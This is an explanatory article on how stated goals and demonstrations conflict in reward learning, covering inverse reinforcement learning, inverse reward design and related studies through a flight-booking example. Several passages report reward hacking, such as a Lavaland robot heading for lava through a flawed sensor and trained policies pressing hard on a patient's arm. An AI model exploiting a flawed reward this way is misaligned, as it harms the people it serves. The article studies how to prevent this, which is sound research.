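# Conflicts between stated goals and demonstrations as evidence that the goal is wrong

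## Stated goals, demonstrations and what counts as a conflict

People can tell a machine what they want by stating a goal, either in ordinary words or as a formula that scores outcomes. They can also supply behaviour for the machine to learn from, as when an engineer guides a robot arm through a task or a customer shops as usual while software keeps a record. The two usually agree, but they conflict when a person states a goal and then behaves in a way that scores badly under that goal. The behaviour may be a mistake, or the machine may misinterpret it. The person may also have misdescribed what she wants, in which case the behaviour is evidence against the stated goal. Researchers in robotics, statistics and economics have all worked on parts of this problem, using much of the same mathematics.

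### The stated goal and the true reward

A *reward function* gives each way of behaving a number, higher for better. Many researchers build it as a weighted sum. They pick a few measurable quantities, which they call features, such as dollars spent or hours taken, and give each one a weight:

R(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Here f₁(x) is the amount of the first quantity that behaviour x accumulates, or the average amount if the outcome varies. These amounts are the *feature counts* of x. The weights represent the person's preferences. A negative weight on dollars means that the person prefers to spend less, and the ratio of two weights is the rate at which the person would trade one quantity for the other.

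*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) has a small example that makes this easy to check by hand. A software assistant must book Alice one of four flights: nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 or one hour for $9. Only price and duration matter. Let r be the weight on an hour divided by the weight on a dollar, which is the dollar value Alice puts on an hour of her time. The five-hour flight costs $1 more than the nine-hour flight and saves four hours, so it is better when r is above 1/4. The two-hour flight costs another $4 and saves another three hours, so it is better than the five-hour flight when r is above 4/3. The one-hour flight costs another $3 and saves one more hour, so it is best when r is above 3.

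Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings are mostly cheap ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues represent her statement as a weight of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour, so r is 9. They represent the preference her bookings suggest as −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour, so r is 1/9. The exact nines are a modelling choice, since Alice would choose the one-hour flight for any r above 3 and the nine-hour flight for any r below 1/4.

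The *true reward* is the function that scores behaviour as Alice actually wants it scored. Nobody observes it directly. Her *stated goal* is what she says or writes down. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) calls this the *proxy reward* and treats it as evidence about the true reward. The two can differ harmlessly. Suppose Alice talks as though an hour were worth $9 to her. If it is really worth $5, the assistant still books the flight she wants. If it is really worth $2, she wanted the two-hour flight and the assistant books the wrong one. *Goal misspecification* is a difference that changes which behaviour is best. Whether a difference does this depends on the available options. If a half-hour flight at $13 is also available, the gap between $5 and $9 matters, because that flight is worth its price only to someone who values an hour at more than $8.

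### Learning a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the machine finds behaviour that scores well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the inverse problem in machine learning to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, and show that economists who study sequences of choices had independently arrived at much the same equations. The reward is inferred from a set of *demonstrations*. A demonstration is behaviour that an observer takes to reflect what a person wants, whether or not the person performed it for the machine's benefit.

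Taking people to be perfect choosers does not work for long. One booking of the nine-hour flight would prove that r is below 1/4, one booking of the one-hour flight next month would prove that it is above 3, and then no value of r would be left. So most researchers assume that people choose well on the whole, but not always. The usual formula is the Boltzmann model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write for a person picking an option c from a *choice set* C:

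P(c | R) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The Boltzmann model gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times its reward, divided by the total over all options so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward. An option that scores g points below another is less likely by a factor of exp(βg), so larger mistakes are less likely. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a value of β has meaning only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

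For tasks with many steps, the same formula applies to each step, but the long-run value of an action, usually written Q, replaces the immediate reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this version and calls it the standard model.

The Boltzmann formula can be derived from two different accounts of why a person's choices look random. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough, on average within some margin of the best. In the economists' derivation, the person makes no mistake. She picks the best option given everything she sees, but her choices look random to an observer who doesn't see some of it, such as which airline has better seats. Rawat and Rust show that this gives exactly the Boltzmann formula if the hidden considerations follow a particular bell-like distribution. Because both accounts lead to the same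 formula, it can't be used to determine whether Alice made an odd booking by mistake or because she knew something the observer didn't.

A choice model runs from rewards to behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(R | c) = P(c | R) · P(R) / Σ P(c | R′) · P(R′), summing over the candidate rewards R′

The candidates make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of rewards that the machine treats as possible. Each starts with a prior probability P(R). The Boltzmann model gives the *likelihood* P(c | R), the probability of the observed choice c if R is the true reward. Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all candidates, gives the *posterior*, the candidate's probability given the choice. The choice raises a candidate's probability if it was more likely under that candidate than under its rivals on average, but it cannot raise the probability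 of a reward outside the hypothesis space.

### When a demonstration conflicts with a goal

If Alice means exactly what she says, each dollar takes one point off a flight's score and each hour takes off nine. The Boltzmann model then gives the chance that she books each flight.

| Flight | Best when r is | Score under the stated goal | Chance at β = 0.01 | Chance at β = 0.1 | Chance at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
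| 9 hours, $1 | below 1/4 | −82 | 16% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 5 hours, $2 | 1/4 to 4/3 | −47 | 23% | 3.4% | practically 0 |
| 2 hours, $6 | 4/3 to 3 | −24 | 29% | 34% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour, $9 | above 3 | −18 | 31% | 62% | 99.8% |

A demonstration *conflicts* with a stated goal if a person who wanted what she stated would be unlikely to give it. At β = 0.1, booking the nine-hour flight is a conflict, because if Alice wanted what she stated, she would book it on about one trip in a thousand. At β = 0.01, the same booking would not be unusual. Whether a demonstration is a conflict therefore depends on how reliable Alice's choices are in the machine's model of her.

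Whether a choice conflicts with a stated goal also depends on the choice set. If the one-hour and two-hour flights had sold out before Alice reached the website, the five-hour flight was the shortest she could book, and the model at β = 0.1 gives a 97% chance that she would choose it over the nine-hour one. An assistant that treated the sold-out flights as available would count this booking against her statement, even though it fits.

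Raw probability is a poor measure of surprise for a long record, because any particular sequence of fifty bookings is improbable under every goal. Statisticians have a standard way to check whether data conflict with an analyst's prior beliefs, which measures surprise by a tail probability instead. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes how the analyst picks a summary of the data, works out which values of that summary the prior beliefs predict, and calculates how often a value at least as extreme as the observed one would occur.

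The same test works on Alice. We can take five past trips with the same four flights on sale and count how often she chose one of the two slow ones. If she meant what she said, each trip has a 3.5% chance of a slow booking at β = 0.1. She would book at least one slow flight in five trips 16% of the time, so a single slow booking is no cause for concern. She would book four or more about eight times in a million. The prediction has to come from the goal as she stated it, before anyone adjusts it to fit her bookings. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) warns that checks using beliefs already updated on the data are poorly calibrated, which can make a surprising result hard to recognise.

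How low the tail probability must be to count as a conflict depends on what the assistant would do in response. An assistant that can easily ask Alice a question might reasonably treat one chance in ten as worth raising, while one that would have to cancel a ticket needs stronger evidence.

### Noise, incompleteness and failure

Three other things look like a conflict from a distance, and each calls for a different response.

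*Noise* is a small slip. For example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but once, in a hurry, books the two-hour one. That flight scores only six points lower under her stated goal, and at β = 0.1 the model predicts she will book it on about a third of trips, so the demonstration gives almost no reason to doubt what she said. Repeated choices are stronger evidence because slips vary from trip to trip. If Alice passed over the one-hour flight on ten trips out of ten, the probability of that under her stated goal would be about six in 100,000. The modest explanation that an hour is worth $2 to her, not $9, would then become much more plausible than a run of accidents.

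*Incompleteness* is a gap in the stated goal that the demonstration fills. If Alice always flies in the morning, this doesn't contradict her goal, because she never mentioned the time of day. It is a mistake to treat an unmentioned feature as having a weight of zero, because ten morning flights in a row would then look very improbable and be taken for a conflict. A better test is whether some setting of the unmentioned weights makes the behaviour probable while the stated weights stay as they are. If one does, the goal was incomplete; otherwise, there is a conflict.

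Whether a demonstration conflicts with a stated goal or completes it can depend on the goal's exact wording. If Alice had said only that she dislikes long flights, she would have left open how much she would pay to avoid them, and her cheap bookings would have filled that gap by showing that she wouldn't pay much. But "the shortest" picks out one flight whatever the others cost, so her cheap bookings conflict with it. *Masked IRL* (2025), a method for teaching robots from demonstrations and language together, depends on instructions that leave gaps for demonstrations to fill. In one example, a person says "Stay away" and shows the robot a path that keeps clear of a laptop but also happens to run close to the person. The instruction does not name the thing to avoid, and the path alone could mean several things. Together they mean that the robot should stay away from the laptop.

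*Failure* is the hardest of the three to recognise. The demonstrator wanted exactly what she stated, tried for it and missed. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a player who wants a blue gem in a puzzle of keys and locked doors. The player spends the first key on a door that leads nearer to the gem, without realising that the way through requires two other keys, and gets stuck. Random noise on each action describes this badly, because the player was following a plan that was too short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a person who looks ahead through a limited number of possible positions, acts on the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. Such a person can be expected to reach dead ends, and the method identifies the blue gem as the goal by the end of the failed attempt. It also outperformed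 a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning over a range of puzzles.

A false belief about the world can have the same effect. Suppose the nine-hour flight crosses eight time zones, so it leaves at nine and lands at ten, local time. Alice misreads the timetable, thinks the flight is cheap and takes only an hour, and books it. Her choice makes sense given what she believes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies "misguided" users like her, who act nearly optimally in the world as they imagine it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people understand how the world works, learned the wrong rewards from them. When the researchers estimated the users' mistaken beliefs and included them in the choice model, the method recovered accurate rewards.

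Seeing more bookings will not help the assistant tell whether Alice misreads timetables or prefers cheap flights. Random slips would vary from one booking to the next, but if she misreads timetables the same way every time, her bookings will look just like those of someone who prefers cheap flights. The assistant needs another kind of evidence, such as how Alice reacts when the flight turns out to take nine hours.

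### Two defaults

Engineers rarely work through all this before building a system. Most systems are built on one of two default assumptions, either that the stated goal is right and contrary demonstrations are defective, or that behaviour is the only evidence that counts.

The assumption that the goal is right is common in robotics, and there it often makes sense. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, had 40 recordings of a simulated robot arm fitting a peg into one hole, made by a trained controller, and wanted the arm to learn to fit pegs into holes with other shapes and in other places. Copying the recordings would miss the new holes. They used them as hints about where to explore, by adding a bonus to the reward:

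R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Φ is an estimate, based on the recordings, of how promising a situation is. Ng and colleagues had already proved that a bonus of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whatever Φ is. Guo and colleagues chose it because they did not want demonstrations from another task to affect what counts as optimal in the new one. With this bonus, the demonstrations can speed up learning but cannot correct the goal.

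*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses a blunter method, the Q-filter. The learner imitates a demonstrated action only when it estimates that the action will bring more long-run reward than the one it would have taken itself. If Alice's stated goal is the reward, her cheap bookings score −82 or −47 and the one-hour flight scores −18, so the filter discards every cheap booking.

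Researchers still work this way. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) builds on the Q-filter, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes filtering by reward as a common approach when demonstrations are poor or come from a different task. *GR-RL* (2025), a system that taught a robot to lace shoes, cuts out the stretches of a human operator's demonstration after which the estimated chance of success drops. It is hard to object to this when nobody doubts that the lace should go through the hole. The same procedure is unsafe when the goal is in doubt, because filtering by a wrong goal will remove the demonstrations that could have shown it was wrong.

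Some recent work defaults to the stated goal only where the goal and demonstration really disagree. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy that takes both a spoken-style instruction and a set of demonstrations. When the instruction did not mention the order in which to put two objects away, the robot used the demonstrated order in 84.1% of runs. When the instruction gave the opposite order to the demonstrations, the robot completed the instructed order in 78.8% of runs, against 45.0% for a comparison system. Treating incomplete instructions differently from conflicting ones is an advance, but Liang and colleagues count obedience to the instruction as success, so a robot would get no credit for noticing that the instruction was wrong.

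Inverse reinforcement learning in its plain form takes the opposite default and infers goals from demonstrations alone. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, including how they trade traffic against distance, hills and scenery. The learned preferences improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The researchers did not have to ask travellers for their preferences, which few could have stated as a set of weights.

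Economists have long preferred evidence from behaviour because people often do not do what they say they will, which *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) calls the obvious disadvantage of asking. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared statements with choices as ways to teach AI agents people's attitudes to risk. On average, people conveyed their preferences better through choices, and as few as two well-chosen choices could be as informative as a statement. However, the study measured success by how well the agents predicted people, and an agent could easily predict a person's bad habit without learning that the person wants to break it.

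Behaviour is also consistent with more goals than it seems to be. If Alice always takes the nine-hour flight, an hour of her time is probably worth less than 25 cents to her, but 20 cents and 2 cents fit equally well, and the difference will matter on another route. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that one can fit any pattern of choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Such a reward is useless as an account of what the person wants, but the choices alone can't rule it out.

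In some settings, too, the statement may be the better guide. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) looked at young adults and their social media feeds, where the software usually learns from what people click on. It argues that what they say they want, given time to reflect, is closer to their real preferences than what they do while scrolling, though it concedes that the real preferences may be impossible to ascertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which trusting either words or behaviour can fail. Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A machine that trusts her words gets her lunch wrong if she said "toast" to impress her friends, while one that trusts her behaviour gets it wrong if she is trying to eat better and gives in to cake in weak moments.

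## The stated goal as evidence: inverse reward design

*Inverse reward design* is an alternative to both defaults. The machine still learns mainly from the stated goal, but treats it as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a definition. Writing down a reward is an action, like booking a flight, and the designer does it because she expects good behaviour to follow. So the machine can work out which true rewards would have led her to write that one. The answer depends on which situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

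### Writing a reward as a choice

*Inverse Reward Design* begins with the *reward design problem*, an idea from earlier work by Satinder Singh and colleagues. The problem has four parts: a true reward, a *training environment*, a set of rewards that the designer could write down, and a model of how the machine will behave under each one. The training environment is the world in which the designer expects the machine to work, including the situations that can arise, the actions available and what each action leads to. She tries to pick a reward that makes the machine's behaviour in that world score well under the true reward. Inverse reward design is the reverse problem, in which the machine infers the true reward from the reward she picked and the environment she picked it for.

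The inference depends on one assumption, which is that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the formula is:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w is a candidate for the true weights, and M̃ is the training environment. The machine accumulates feature counts φ̃, on average, when it pursues w̃ in M̃. The product w · φ̃ is then the true score of the behaviour her stated goal causes. This is the Boltzmann model again, but the options are now the rewards she could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing them.

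The written weights affect this formula only through the behaviour they produce. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths, and she never thinks about lava. A true reward that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it give identical scores to everything the robot could do in a world without lava. Her written reward is therefore equally probable under either, and the robot learns nothing about lava from its omission, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would give lava a weight of zero.

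People often interpret a statement by comparing it with what the speaker could have said instead. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Inverse reward design similarly compares the reward a designer wrote with the ones she could have written.

Some evidence suggests that designers do work roughly this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published research on self-driving cars and reports designers' accounts of how they chose the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A reward made this way is evidence of what produced acceptable driving in the engineers' tests, but it is much weaker evidence about conditions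 they never tested.

### The cost of the calculation

The formula gives the probability of a written reward only up to a constant. To get the probability itself, the machine must divide by the sum of exp(β · w · φ) over every reward the designer could have written. This sum differs for each candidate true reward, so the machine can't ignore it when comparing them.

Each term in the total takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour that written reward would cause. With ten features and ten possible weights for each, there are ten billion written rewards to plan for. Statisticians call such a likelihood *doubly intractable*. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) avoids most of this computation by asking the designer to choose from a short list of rewards, so that the total covers only that list.

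*Inverse Reward Design* has two approximations for the case where she could have written anything. The first takes a random sample of possible written rewards, plans for each, and adds up the results. The researchers found that it helped to include the candidate true reward in the sample. The second replaces the total over written rewards with a total over behaviours:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)^β, where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), summing over every behaviour ξ possible in M̃

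Both versions of the constant prevent a candidate reward from looking good merely by giving high scores to everything. Dividing by the total means that a candidate gains only if it scores the designer's intended behaviour well compared with the alternatives. Only the second version counts behaviours that no written reward would produce among those alternatives.

### A stated goal as imaginary demonstrations

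The second approximation has a simple interpretation. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common way of learning rewards from behaviour, the probability of one demonstration ξ is exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w). This is the Boltzmann model with its coefficient set to 1. Suppose a person gives n independent demonstrations, with average feature counts φ̃. Multiplying their probabilities together gives:

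exp(n · w · φ̃) / Z(w)^n

With n equal to β, this is the expression in the approximation. So a stated goal has the same effect as β demonstrations of the behaviour it would produce in the training environment if taken literally. The machine can compute that behaviour and then learn from it in the ordinary way, as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the machine assumes she is better at writing rewards, so the goal then counts as more demonstrations.

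To apply this to Alice's flights, suppose that when she told her assistant to book the shortest flight, she was thinking of an older route with only two flights, a two-hour one for $10 and a ten-hour one for $6. The shorter flight costs $4 more and saves eight hours, so it is better for anyone who values an hour at more than 50 cents. As before, r is the dollar value of an hour to her, and each dollar takes one point off a flight's score. The assistant considers three values of r, equally probable at the start, and counts her statement as five imaginary bookings of the two-hour flight.

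| Candidate r | Best flight on the old route | Chance of booking the two-hour flight there | Probability after her statement | Best of the four flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 hours, $10 | practically 100% | 52% | 1 hour, $9 |
| 1 | 2 hours, $10 | 98% | 48% | 5 hours, $2 |
| 1/9 | 10 hours, $6 | 4% | practically 0 | 9 hours, $1 |

Her words seemed to mean an r of 9, but an r of 1 explains them almost as well, because someone who values an hour at $1 would also have wanted the shorter flight on that route. The statement does rule out an r of 1/9. It would have been much stronger evidence if she had been looking at the four flights when she made it. The imaginary bookings would then have been of the one-hour flight at $9, and the probability of an r of 1 would have dropped to about one in 20 million.

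### What a contrary booking contradicts

Now suppose Alice books the five-hour flight for $2. This clearly conflicts with her literal goal. But she gave the goal with the old route in mind, and an r of 1 makes both her statement and her booking reasonable. The booking is consistent with what she meant and conflicts only with how the assistant extended her words to a choice she hadn't thought about.

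If she books the nine-hour flight instead, her booking really does conflict with her statement about the old route, because no value of r fits both. That flight is the best choice only if r is below 1/4, and the statement fits only if r is above 1/2. Either the booking or the statement was a mistake, or the assistant has misunderstood one of them.

Under inverse reward design, a demonstration conflicts with the stated goal only if it is improbable under every reward that would have made the goal sensible to write in the situations its author was considering. Being improbable under the goal as written is not enough. A demonstration in one of those situations can contradict the goal directly, but one in a new situation often fills in part of the reward that the goal left undetermined, even when the goal's wording seems to cover the case.

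The weakness is that the machine has to know which situations the person had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes the training environment is known, which is reasonable for an engineer with a folder of test scenarios, but a traveller who says "the shortest" keeps no such record. If the assistant guesses too broadly, it will find conflicts that aren't there, and if it guesses too narrowly, it will treat almost any booking as consistent with what she said. In the extreme case, it assumes she was thinking of a route with only one flight, so it learns nothing from her words and every later booking is compatible with them.

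### Lavaland

*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. They compared a robot that maximised the stated reward with robots that used one of the two approximations to infer a range of possible true rewards and then planned cautiously.

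In the two simpler conditions, the robot could recognise terrain directly. One condition gave it a separate indicator for lava. Since lava never appeared in training, any weight on that indicator would have produced the same training behaviour, so the robot could infer that the stated weight meant nothing. The other condition tested *reward hacking*, in which a machine scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may head for the lava if it is nearer than the real target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on, because a reward based on either sensor would have explained the designer's choice equally well.

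In the two harder conditions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, instead of indicators for lava and the other terrains. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the raw numbers to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

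The robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava substantially less often than the robot that took it literally. The pattern was much the same when the robots worked from raw readings as in the simpler conditions, even though the designer had forgotten about lava and built nothing to detect it. Lava cells gave unfamiliar readings, and many rewards that fitted the training terrain would have scored those readings badly.

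All the robots did worse with the classifier. It had to give every lava cell one of the three familiar labels, so on a whole map there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target. The inference also became harder. The training behaviour came from a reward on labels, which is not a weighted sum of the raw numbers, so the robot had to find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Finding a match was much easier with raw numbers.

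Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features limits the method more generally. If the robot's only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, probably no weighted sum of the three would score terrain as the designer wanted. The true reward would then be outside the hypothesis space.

### Acting on an uncertain goal

A range of possible rewards is useful only if the machine plans differently because of it. The obvious method, maximising the average reward over the possibilities, ignores the uncertainty when rewards are weighted sums, because it gives the same plan as using the average weights. After Alice's statement, her average r is about 5, so the assistant books the one-hour flight as if she had said an hour was worth $5.

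*Inverse Reward Design* uses *risk-averse planning* instead. The machine samples rewards from the posterior, finds each plan's lowest score under any of them, and picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. Scores need a reference point for this to work. If the assistant compares raw scores for the four flights, the worst case is always an r of 9, because each hour then lowers the score more, and it books the one-hour flight again. It books a different flight if it measures each one against the two-hour flight for $10 that it would have booked on the old route. The one-hour flight is 10 points better than the reference at an r of 9 but only 2 points better at an r of 1. The five-hour flight is 5 points better at an r of 1 and 19 points worse at an r of 9. The two-hour flight for $6 is 4 points better at both values, so the assistant books it, even though it is not the best flight at either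 value.

In preliminary tests in Lavaland, using training behaviour as the reference point worked better than the two alternatives tried. Letting the worst-case reward vary from step to step also worked better than fixing one for the whole path. The machine has only a limited sample of rewards, and a single sampled reward may not capture the danger in every type of terrain.

The drawback of this caution is that the machine avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. A robot that steers round lava because it can't infer how the designer would score it will also steer round a pot of gold. If none of the flights on Alice's old route served a meal, some rewards in the sample will penalise meals, and the assistant will tend to avoid flights that serve one. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges this limitation and predicts that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of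 the posterior.

Recent work on worst-case planning has the same difficulty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a reference policy, a known way of behaving, in place of the training environment. It assumes the true reward could be any function that correlates to a chosen degree with the stated reward in the situations the reference policy visits. The machine then learns to do as well as possible under the worst such reward. The correlation doesn't constrain that reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so unfamiliar actions can look arbitrarily bad.

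Liu and colleagues recognise that this could make a machine too cautious, so they offer a second version that considers only weighted sums of known features. They tested the general version on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, and the weighted-sum version on those where the reward had several features. Both had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps the machine close to the reference policy. But the weighted-sum version lost some of its advantage when they scored it on features missing from its training, such as political costs, which the stated reward in the pandemic task left out. Using a list of known features makes the machine's caution more reasonable only if the list includes the things the person cares about.

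### Designers who misjudge the machine

In the cases so far, the designer has forgotten something about the world. She may also be wrong about what the machine will do with the reward she writes. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that this second mistake is a separate cause of misspecification and that inverse reward design cannot deal with it.

They start from expectations, which are requirements on how often the machine visits certain states. In the simplest case, it must reach some states and avoid others. The person writes a reward that would make the machine meet all her expectations if the world were as she pictures it. The reward is misspecified if at least one of the best ways to pursue it in the machine's actual world breaks an expectation.

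Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example is a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the switches, so she writes a reward that favours the wrong one. She believes this reward is right, and she would reject any reward that worked because she would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single true reward that holds in both her world and the machine's, which rules out methods that look for one.

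The example is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The machine can't act once it reaches an end state, and rewards attach to actions, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward the safe state itself, the same reward would work in both worlds. She would get what she wanted even though the machine pressed a different switch from the one she expected. The objection is strongest when people include their methods in a reward as well as their aims, which they often do. If Alice misreads the timetable as before and mistakes the nine-hour flight for a one-hour one, she might ask for flights that leave at nine and land at ten, and get the longest flight available.

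Inverse reward design could handle this case if the assistant used Alice's mistaken version of the timetable as the training environment. In that version, the instruction selects a one-hour flight, so she probably wants a short one. The assistant would need to know about her mistake. The method that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose has a similar requirement, since it assumes access to the person's beliefs. It uses those beliefs and the stated reward to find the states that every optimal policy would visit, which might be goals, and the states that none would visit, which might be forbidden. It then searches for real-world behaviour that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If it finds none, it queries the person about particular states.

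They tested this on small grid worlds in which the person had a false belief, such as not knowing about a moving walkway. On the largest walkway grid, with 121 cells, their method asked about 14 questions on average and broke no expectations, while a version of inverse reward design broke between three and four. That version gave a high reward to every possible goal state and a negative reward to every possible forbidden state, then planned using those rewards, instead of computing a posterior over rewards. The comparison shows the value of asking questions when the person's beliefs are wrong, but it is little evidence about how full inverse reward design would have done.

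### One reward for each environment

If a stated goal is evidence only about the situations its author considered, a designer can state several goals, one for each situation, and leave the machine to combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, developed this approach. Engineers usually look for one reward that works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let them write a separate reward for each environment and multiply the likelihoods:

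P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

The separate goals may contradict one another as written. Alice asks for the shortest flight on the old route, but for the cheapest on another route, where a one-hour flight is $12 and a three-hour flight is $6. Together they are still evidence of how she values time, since the first implies that an hour is worth more than 50 cents to her and the second that it is worth less than $3. From the list of four, an assistant that combines them would book the five-hour flight if her r is below 4/3 and the two-hour flight if it is above.

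Ratner and colleagues ran two main user studies. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set rewards for navigation on five grids. In the second, 60 people did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person tried both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. The resulting behaviour in new environments had 69.8% less *regret*, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Users also rated the method 84.6% higher for ease of use.

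Part of this improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from dividing up the work. To test this, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards that people had written for all the environments at once. This reduced regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

Follow-up studies on grids found smaller average gains. The method took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, both methods were easy, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The reduction in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

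In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so that everyone would be aiming at the same true reward. This made the designer's job easier than usual, because real designers have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like, and they can get that wrong too.

Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. *Inverse Reward Design* lists this assumption among its model's simplifications. If Alice always forgets baggage fees, her stated goals for ten routes will all contain the same mistake. The assistant will treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence and become very confident in the wrong answer. A different kind of evidence might correct it, such as a booking in which she pays more for a ticket that includes baggage.

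### Where the idea stands in 2026

Much recent research still treats the stated reward as imperfect but omits the full Bayesian calculation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps a region of weights consistent with what the person has said and narrows it by asking which of two outcomes she prefers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) learns a correction to the stated reward, on the grounds that people can supply one reward more easily than a probability distribution over rewards. Earlier, *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looked for new environments in which the current reward might lead to high regret, so that the designer could consider them before deployment.

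Language models now design many reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes several reward functions, the system trains a machine on each, and the model revises the ones that worked best. Many of these systems keep the rewards that produce the highest-scoring behaviour on a benchmark during training, so the central assumption of inverse reward design holds almost by construction. But the benchmark is itself a stand-in for what people want.

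The study found that the two can differ widely. On tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of the figures flailed their way forward. A policy trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were authors on the study, but these failures are easy to see. If a machine tried to infer the true reward behind one of these written rewards, it would probably recover the benchmark, and so would learn about a person's wishes only as far as the benchmark captures them.

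In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer who conveys a reward once, before a very capable machine learns about its environment and maximises that reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, the reward is safe only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The amount grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the machine needs in case most safe outcomes are unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest this could mean millions or billions of terabytes.

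Marklund and colleagues do not discuss inverse reward design, but their argument covers a machine that builds its reward from a designer's message, as inverse reward design does when it settles on one reward. The argument also applies to risk-averse planning, because the worst-case score of each outcome is itself a fixed reward. Better inference extracts more of the information already in a statement but does not add any.

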